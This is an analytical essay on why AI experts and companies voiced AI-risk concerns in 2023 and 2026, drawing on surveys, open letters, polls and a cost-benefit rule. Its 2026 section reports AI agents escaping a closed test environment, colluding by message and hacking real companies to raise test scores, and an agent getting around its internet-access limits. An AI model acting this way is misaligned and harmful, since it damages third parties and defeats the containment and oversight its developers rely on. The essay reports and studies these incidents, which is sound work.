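The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, puts the number of signatures at more than 27,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.

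Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award, did not sign. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two days later he told a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm, saying we have to worry about this."

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the introduction to the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisers explain that they kept it short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. In effect, they set out to make the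 kind of alarm that the permission view describes.

The May statement was easier to sign than the March letter because it named no policy. Hinton told the May conference that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries compete. He could endorse the statement without supporting a pause. In the rule for when a person reacts, signing had almost no cost, c, apart from the social penalty, s. The signatures therefore show that many prominent people no longer feared looking foolish, or never had, but they don't show what those people would give up to reduce the risk.

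### What a listener could learn

Expert testimony is evidence for anyone who knows less than the expert, even if the expert reports no new data. Its strength depends on how much more likely the expert is to speak up when there is danger than when there is none. Suppose a scientist of Hinton's standing would have a 10% chance of publicly turning against his own field if AI were a serious danger, and a 2% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and a newspaper reader who put the chance of serious danger at 5% should raise it to about 21%.

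The 2% is low because Hinton had reasons to keep quiet. He had worked on neural networks for about fifty years, and he told the *New York Times* that he regretted part of that work. The chief executives' signatures are harder to interpret. A chief executive would not normally want to tell customers that the company's product might help cause human extinction, but might gain by making it sound powerful or by inviting rules that burden smaller rivals. A reader who suspects either motive should put the ratio for those signatures closer to 1.

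A reader also should not treat each expert as independent evidence. Hinton and Bengio had seen the same systems, and Bengio cites one of Hinton's talks in explaining his own position. If Bengio's reversal were independent of Hinton's and equally strong evidence, the estimate would rise from 21% to 57%. If it had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 once the reader knew of Hinton's, the estimate would rise to 28%. The reader should also count Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and expects people to stay in control of the machines they build.

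Most of the 27,000 people who signed the March letter knew no more about AI than the newspaper reader did. He learned little about the danger from their signatures, but he did learn that he would have company if he worried about it, so the signatures mainly raised q, the share of onlookers who would approve. Even Hinton's reversal probably affected an AI researcher largely in this way. She had read the same papers, and although Hinton might have thought harder about them, his departure changed what her colleagues would think of her more than what she knew. His reversal could therefore be mostly evidence for the newspaper reader and mostly permission for the researcher.

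Grace had anticipated this kind of event in 2021. She thought that news that Stephen Hawking had called AI a problem was arguably closer to a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory at Go, because somebody else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton and Bengio both said they now expected human-level AI much sooner than they once had. In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. According to TechPowerUp (2023), he told the *New York Times* that his old estimate was 30 to 50 years or even longer. People's recollections of their old beliefs often differ in this way, but his estimate had shortened considerably by either account.

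Part of Hinton's reason was an argument about hardware. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he came to believe that they have an advantage, because many copies of a model can run on different machines and share what each one learns. A person who understands quantum mechanics can pass that knowledge to a friend only through a long and painful explanation. He was also impressed that models with far fewer connections than a brain hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as one person. In a podcast interview two years later, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that ChatGPT had changed the public's view, but that his own changed when he realised what digital machines could do that brains could not.

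Engineers had known for decades that they could copy a neural network exactly, so Hinton was responding partly to an old fact whose implications he had only just worked out. This is compatible with the evidence view, since seeing what a known fact implies can be a good reason to change an estimate. But the timing is harder to explain by new data alone, because he could have made the argument years earlier.

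Bengio gives a fuller account of his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by what it got right and concluded that the best systems had more or less mastered language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his own papers that such reasoning needed ingredients that existing methods lacked, but GPT-4's developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

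Bengio's change of mind closely matches the evidence view. He observed something that his theory had made improbable, so he revised the theory. He says his change of mind began before the March letter, which he signed as a result. His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT but needed months to adjust to what it implied.

### What had kept them quiet

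Hinton's silence had more to do with his employer than with embarrassment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, which he could not do while Google paid him. Retirement removed this conflict of interest, which public approval would not have done. It also made his testimony better evidence. He told the BBC that his praise for Google would be more credible if he didn't work there, and listeners could apply the same reasoning to his warnings.

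Hinton had not been completely silent while at Google, where he told CBS that people had to think hard about how to control machines that might improve themselves. He also had less to say in earlier years. He told his podcast interviewer that others had recognised the risk of machines becoming smarter than people 20 years ago, and that he had been slow to do so. Neural networks were then so much worse than people at vision and language, he said, that the idea of their becoming smarter "seems silly". He appears to mean that it was improbable, in which case his silence reflected rational doubt. But a scientist who finds an idea silly also knows how his colleagues would regard someone who took it seriously, and he may not be able to separate that knowledge from his own judgment of the idea.

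Bengio's explanation is the more troubling one for both views. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about losing control of AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career, and he describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". To accept the argument, he would have had to ask whether his life's work might be harmful. He writes that most people want to think well of themselves, so they brush such thoughts aside or look for reassurance.

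A person can avoid a painful belief in this way even when alone. Bengio had already heard the argument, so more of the same information might not have been enough, and his colleagues' approval would not have made doubting the value of his work less painful. He adds that his own thinking may still be biased. The concern of people around him may also have helped him face the question, although he credits the machines.

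He suggests a further reason for silence by quoting the physicist Leo Szilard on the early days of nuclear research. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Yudkowsky had used Fermi's 90% confidence that it was impossible as an example of how badly experts forecast. But a researcher can reasonably estimate 10%, keep quiet because she thinks scientists shouldn't assert what is probably false, and still be wrong not to prepare. The May statement avoided this difficulty because its signatories had to believe only that the risk deserved priority, not that extinction was likely.

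### Yudkowsky's test for false uncertainty

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay offers a thought experiment for people who think they are too uncertain about AGI to act. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels that this is too uncertain to act on. He asks her to imagine that everyone on Earth shares her estimate and believes that a particular policy, P, is the right response. If that feels very different, he argues, then the chance that AGI will take longer is not really what makes her nervous about P.

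The test leaves her 50% estimate of when AGI will arrive unchanged, so he is right that a change in that number can't explain a change in her feelings. But this doesn't show that she was worried about other people's opinions, because the imagined world differs from the real one in several ways.

| What is different in the imagined world | Why her doubt would ease |
|---|---|
| Nobody would think her foolish for acting | The social penalty disappears |
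| Everyone has independently arrived at 50%, or at least accepts it | Her rough guess now has support, so she would gain less by waiting for better information |
| Everyone believes that P is the right response | P is more likely to work than she thought |
| Others are ready to carry out P too | Her own effort may achieve more |

Only the change in the top row removes embarrassment, but the others could matter too. Suppose that AGI would bring a loss of 100 unless somebody prepared for it, that doing P would mean a loss of 15 for her, and that she gives P a one in five chance of preventing the larger loss. The expected benefit of acting is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, so she should not act even if nobody would laugh at her. In the imagined world, where everybody endorses P, she might reasonably give it a three in five chance, which raises the benefit to 30, so she should act. She would feel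 relieved, although embarrassment did not affect her decision in either world.

The test is more useful when the doubt remains. If she still hesitates after imagining that everyone agrees with her and approves of P, other people's opinions can hardly be the cause. She may have some objection to P, or, like Bengio, she may find the conclusion painful whatever anyone else thinks.

A better test would be for her to imagine doing P in secret, with everybody else's beliefs as they are now. She might give money anonymously or study the problem in the evenings. If she would do it in secret but not openly, the audience is holding her back. This test doesn't work for actions that can't be secret, such as signing a letter. It also relies on her predicting her own feelings, and the students in the smoke-filled room were bad at explaining theirs even afterwards. An anonymous survey partly avoids that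 problem because it removes the audience, so people don't have to imagine it gone.

### What researchers answered in private

Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the 2022 and 2023 surveys as nearly identical. If many researchers were privately worried before 2023 but afraid to admit it, their worry should appear in the early surveys. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded them, the worry should appear or grow after those releases.

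| When researchers answered | Number of answers | The outcome they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | High-level machine intelligence having an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, such as human extinction | 5% |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 in the whole survey | The same | 5% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 to this question, out of 2,778 in the survey | Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
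| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,489 to this question | Extinction or permanent, severe weakening of humanity | 10% |

The wording of the 2023 question comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the 2024 results from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The question used in 2016 and 2022 was about a slightly different outcome from the later questions, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

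The median supports the permission view up to 2023. Half the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% years before Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the median was still 5% five months after the extinction statement. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023. Most of the growth in private concern therefore came before the public statements.

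Researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive favour the evidence view. In both 2016 and 2022, they put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that by October 2023 the date had moved to 2047. This shift of 13 years took little more than a year and came just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The respondents had no audience to please, though Hinton's and Bengio's public statements may have influenced some of them.

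The rise in the median from 5% to 10% by December 2024 also looks like a response to evidence, since AI systems had become more capable in the meantime. The AI incidents of 2026 came later, so they can't explain it. But the rise may be smaller than it looks, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. The 2023 survey also asked about extinction in several ways, and under one wording 51% of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. The median for that wording was therefore already at least 10% in 2023.

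Changes in who answers could also shift the figures. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey replied, and if worried people were more likely to reply by then, the median would have risen without anyone changing their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard study, gives an extreme example of self-selection. People who came to a public event on the subject answered a version of the 2023 question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

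### Whether 5% is worry

Grace wrote in 2021 that AI researchers chosen almost at random agree there is a serious risk, citing the 5% median. The median doesn't support this if "agree" means that most of them were seriously worried, because half of the respondents gave 5% or less. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) therefore held both views.

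Some of them may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys give reason to suspect that people answer such questions loosely. In 2016, researchers asked when machines could do every task gave a date 44 years away, while others asked when all occupations could be automated gave one 121 years away. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving socially desirable answers to a question they could not answer. A less damning explanation is that the second group had first forecast when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have wanted their final date to be consistent with those forecasts. Either way, small changes in the questions can produce very different answers.

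Even a researcher who sincerely believed in a 5% risk might see no reason to act, because her leaving the field would barely lower it. She could carry on without any embarrassment to overcome. But engineers would never accept a bridge or a reactor with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A person who gives that figure and feels no alarm has either not thought about what it means or found some way to live with it.

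The statements may also have come from a minority whose estimates were much higher than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%. A quarter of the respondents thus put the risk at 25% or more, and they would be enough to fill a long list of signatories on their own. In 2023 the mean was already three times the median, which also suggests that some estimates were very high. If these people signed, the letters may have revealed more about the size of an outspoken minority than about a silent majority.

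Hanania concludes from the spread of estimates that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider can learn little from it. A commenter on his article replied that estimates of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, a serious effort to reduce the risk. The commenter is right about how much to worry, but the spread still matters when deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk, since halting all progress would be easier to justify at 17% than at 2%.

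The surveys did not ask researchers what they thought the others would answer, which would be the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance. If researchers had guessed in 2022 that the median answer was 0.1% when it was 5%, a public statement could have freed many of them to speak. If they had guessed about right, they could not have learned much about one another from it.

Opinion on what to do about the risk does seem to have moved. Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Either better evidence or wider permission could have produced that change.

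### Looking back on the 2017 prediction

The events of 2023 did not refute Yudkowsky's prediction that AGI would have no fire alarm. Prominent researchers still disputed the danger, and those who accepted it did not agree on a response. The signatories of the March letter wanted a six-month pause, while Hinton did not expect a halt to be possible. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. A week later, he argued in a magazine article for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He had predicted this sort of disagreement in his 2017 essay, saying that if anyone proposed an alarm and a plan to go with it, the next person would propose something completely different.

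Some of his more specific forecasts did worse. He expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep publishing articles against worrying about the destruction of life on Earth, even when AGI was nearly complete. In 2023, three of the most important lab heads signed a statement that treated extinction as a real possibility. He also expected any general panic to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film and concerned with trivial dangers. The public and Hinton did worry about lesser dangers such as faked images, but a real advance in AI started the alarm.

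Yudkowsky was also mistaken about one of the signs that researchers had said would convince them. Some had written that they would take AGI seriously once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he thought that by then the AI would already be an AGI. ChatGPT passed something close to this test for Bengio, who concluded that AGI was much nearer but had not arrived. Bengio still expected to have at least five years, so the sign did not come too late to be a warning. His case fits Grace's expectation that the evidence, and society's understanding of it, would keep changing better than it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that people would probably stay in much the same uncertainty until very near the end.

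Yudkowsky had allowed that talk of AGI in ten or fifteen years might become acceptable just before AGI arrived. By May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were giving journalists similar estimates, with little damage to their reputations. This part of his forecast will look impressive if AGI arrives within a few years of those interviews. If it takes several decades, people will have found it easier to speak up than he expected.

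His magazine article also described a reaction that fits his theory poorly. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause extinction, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and it gave him a little hope. These listeners had no professional reputation at stake and had just learned of a danger they hadn't known about. This is only an anecdote, and by 2025 he and Soares were describing the public's response to later warning signs as a shrug.

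Speaking up about AI risk had become easier, but companies still had as much to lose by stopping. The six months that the March signatories had asked for ended in September 2023, and none of the leading companies had paused.

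## The 2026 AI incidents and calls to slow down

The scientists and executives who warned about AI in 2023 could not cite an accident. By the summer of 2026 they could cite several, and within weeks employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. The new facts and the public statements came so close together that either could have changed people's minds. The order of events helps somewhat to separate these explanations, because some people acted before any rival had spoken and others only afterwards.

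The table compares the main steps with the rule that a person reacts when p × L > c + s × (1 − q). Evidence raises p, the probability of danger, and permission raises q, the share of onlookers expected to approve. L is the loss that reacting would avoid.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Term that probably moved |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents attacked other companies | p, for almost everybody |
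| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | q inside the companies, p for outsiders |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | p, at OpenAI |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace | By his own account, p and L |
| 12–13 September | Rival executives agree with him | q, and what each company expects the others to do |
| 14 September | President Trump mocks the idea | q, downwards, among his supporters |
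| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses again | p, at OpenAI |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training | Neither p nor q, clearly |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, and did all this to score higher on the test.

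METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

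This was much better evidence than the contrived laboratory tests that people had shrugged at, as Yudkowsky and Soares complained in 2025, because the agents attacked real companies that nobody had chosen as targets. But OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so it was less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights. The damage was also small. A person could reasonably conclude that AI companies were bad at containing their tests, and learn little about whether AI might one day escape human control for good.

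### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They said they were worried that companies were close to automating AI research, so that systems might improve faster than people could learn to control them. They added that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated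 research*).

The letter is the nearest thing in these events to an alarm that gives permission, and Scott Alexander praised it for that reason. The signatures give some idea of how much permission people still needed. In the copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories (about 24%) were anonymous, and only 70 left a public comment. So roughly a quarter of the signatories still saw some reason not to sign under their own names, even alongside senior executives. They may have been thinking of a future employer or of strangers on the internet, rather than of ridicule.

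For people outside the companies, the letter was evidence. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey cited both the break-ins and "the serious warnings from the people building them" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). He thought the incidents showed the need for mandatory rules. We cannot tell from his statement how far he would have gone on either ground alone.

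### Pauses that followed findings

OpenAI's pauses are the best case for the evidence view. By 30 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It made these pauses after looking at what its own agents had done, before any rival chief executive had called for a slower pace.

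Even so, two other things could have produced the same pause. A company whose test environment has just leaked has to repair it before running more tests, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI. Onlookers also favor caution after a public break-in, so the social penalty now fell on failing to react, and OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had carried on. Neither the smoke-filled room experiment nor Yudkowsky's essay deals much with that situation, although it is common after accidents.

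The September pause is harder to attribute to an audience. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run on 20 September got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Both accounts trace the pause to something OpenAI learned about its own systems. By then the president had publicly scorned the idea of slowing down, which should have made a pause less comfortable.

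The rest of the industry was quieter than usual even before any companies agreed to slow down. On 19 August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to the yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. The quiet resembles the gradual escalation that Grace describes, with each company noticing the others' caution, but it may also have been a coincidence of release dates.

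### Amodei's reasons

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), took its title from the letter, which he had signed. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries should coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments should then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

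Both reasons concern p, but his explanation of why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 concerns L. The question then was what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not seriously deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so he thinks that slowing down to study such behaviour would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so a year's delay would now avoid more of the danger. On this account, someone with the same estimate of the danger in both years, and no fear of embarrassment, could have been right to wait in 2023 and act in 2026. Their reason for waiting would have been the kind of rational doubt Grace defends.

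The account is also convenient, since it excuses three years of building. And he had learned between July and September that more than a thousand of his peers would endorse the phrase he was about to use. His reasons are good evidence of what he thinks persuaded him, with the usual caution about how people explain themselves.

### Endorsements that followed a rival

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman agreed with the call within hours, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both of theirs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it. One executive spoke and others followed, which looks like the permission view in action.

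Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all spoken up earlier, which doesn't fit the picture of people staying silent. Altman had told a podcast weeks before that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden". In mid-July, before OpenAI disclosed anything, Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. When Altman replied to Amodei, he said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

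OpenAI did become willing to go further. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's response to the July letter, which was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By 12 September Altman was saying "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic had. Amodei's essay may have made this easier to say. But besides making a similar commitment respectable, a rival's commitment means that both companies will accept limits, so neither falls behind by doing so.

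Musk gave up less by saying "Dario is right." Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that he gave up nothing, and that by 17 September neither he nor Altman had defended the idea against the president. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* adds that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. An endorsement like this gives an onlooker some evidence about q but very little about p.

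Others disagreed with the calls to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He seems to have accepted that particular models could be dangerous but not that this called for a joint response. By Grech's account, Trump rejected the premise, calling it a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has also objected that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That objection concerns c, the cost of reacting, so it would hold even if the danger were real.

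### The autumn

The calls to slow down did not produce an obvious slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November METR released an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR began its analysis before Amodei published his essay, so the comparison doesn't show what the essay changed. It does give outside support to his claim that progress had sped up.

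On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel revealing that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The first stage of training would start in January instead of November, to give the company time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

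If no incident prompted the delay, a sudden rise in p did not either. Fear of ridicule cannot have held Anthropic back until then, because its chief executive had been publicly arguing for a slower pace since September. Perhaps the company was carrying out an earlier decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* offers a less flattering reading. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, and it released its new products on schedule. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The writer still believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

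OpenAI again spoke on the same day as its rival. A few hours after the sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems should become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Competition

A company can believe in the danger, expect nothing but praise for stopping, and still not stop. Suppose a company puts the probability of an AI disaster at 20%, and that the disaster would cost it 1,000. Stopping for a year would cost it 50. If it stops alone, its rivals continue, and it removes only 2.5% of the danger. If they all stop, they remove half. Stopping is then worth

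0.2 × 1,000 × 0.025 = 5 if it stops alone, and

0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 100 if everybody stops.

So the company should join a general halt but not stop alone. Permission makes no difference, because the company faces no social penalty. Even evidence that made disaster certain would make stopping alone worth only 25. But evidence does determine whether the company wants a general halt, which is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is above 10%.

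In the sequel, Amodei pledged that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it to help build more capable ones. He wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. This gap fits well with the explanation that competition limits what a company will do alone, though the 14 days may also be short because he calls them an experiment. Tech Trenches recalls that Anthropic had made an earlier pledge in June to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same.

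The same calculation makes the six-week delay puzzling. A shorter pause gives up less but also avoids less risk, in about the same proportion, so a company that gains nothing from stopping alone for a year gains nothing from six weeks. Anthropic must have expected some other return. One is better security, since a rival that stole the model would gain as much as Anthropic lost. Amodei (2026) describes another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Competition can push towards caution if employees or customers reward it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring about it, which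 would give the other company a false idea of what people want. This would be pluralistic ignorance again, this time in favour of precaution.

The investor David Sacks disputed that the companies are trapped. He argued that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to, and that making such an agreement conditional on their preferred regulations looked like blackmail. He has a point, because the companies chose to enter the race and could at least try to reach an agreement. But an agreement without checks gives each of them a reason to cheat, and American competition law may forbid some of what they would need to agree. Amodei asked for relief from that law, and Altman said on 13 September that OpenAI would not wait for it. The outside evaluators matter more here than any announcement, since they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their word.

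Beliefs about rivals may also be mistaken. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely and learn from American models. If American companies held back new models, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. If this one analyst's estimates are right, a policymaker who resists slowing down because of China is overestimating c, and neither a louder warning about AI nor more approval would correct that.

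### What the polls can show

Anonymous polls are a fair place to look for worry that people hide, because respondents have almost no audience and need no permission to answer. Polls taken before the incidents found plenty of it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction still ranked other issues higher, perhaps because they saw nothing they could do about it. A Minnesota truck driver told reporters in the autumn, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which puts his L in the rule close to zero.

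After the incidents and the essay, worry was widespread:

| Poll, September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity; 48% wanted a pause and 31% did not |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | Most wanted to slow AI down, very few to stop it |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

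The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the others come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the Politico poll, the share who saw a real risk was 15 points higher than the share who wanted a pause. Embarrassment can't easily explain that gap, since respondents answered an online questionnaire. Competition with China may explain it, since most CBS respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

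It is much harder to say how far the incidents moved opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Quinnipiac's March poll of the same title had led with jobs and daily life. YouGov had already recorded a rise in concern during 2025. The best baseline is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that closed on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Even if the centre repeats its questions, any change could reflect the letter, the essay and the president's reply as well as the attack.

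The sharpest change is in the gap between liberals and conservatives. From 2023 to September 2026, the share concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had access to the same news. The split fits Grace's observation that fears become marks of political side, and it resembles the weaker response to COVID-19 figures in places where Trump was popular. But these people answered in private, so their side must have influenced what they believed, or at least what they were willing to tell a pollster, and not just what they dared to do in front of others.

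### Everybody knew about the attack

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) calls the summer's events "a warning shot to us all". Under the definition that AI Impacts cites, a warning shot has to be a global catastrophe, so these incidents don't qualify. The lawmakers meant it in the ordinary sense, a small harm that gives people reason to expect a large one. Amodei reads the attack the same way and asks all companies to behave as if it had happened to them.

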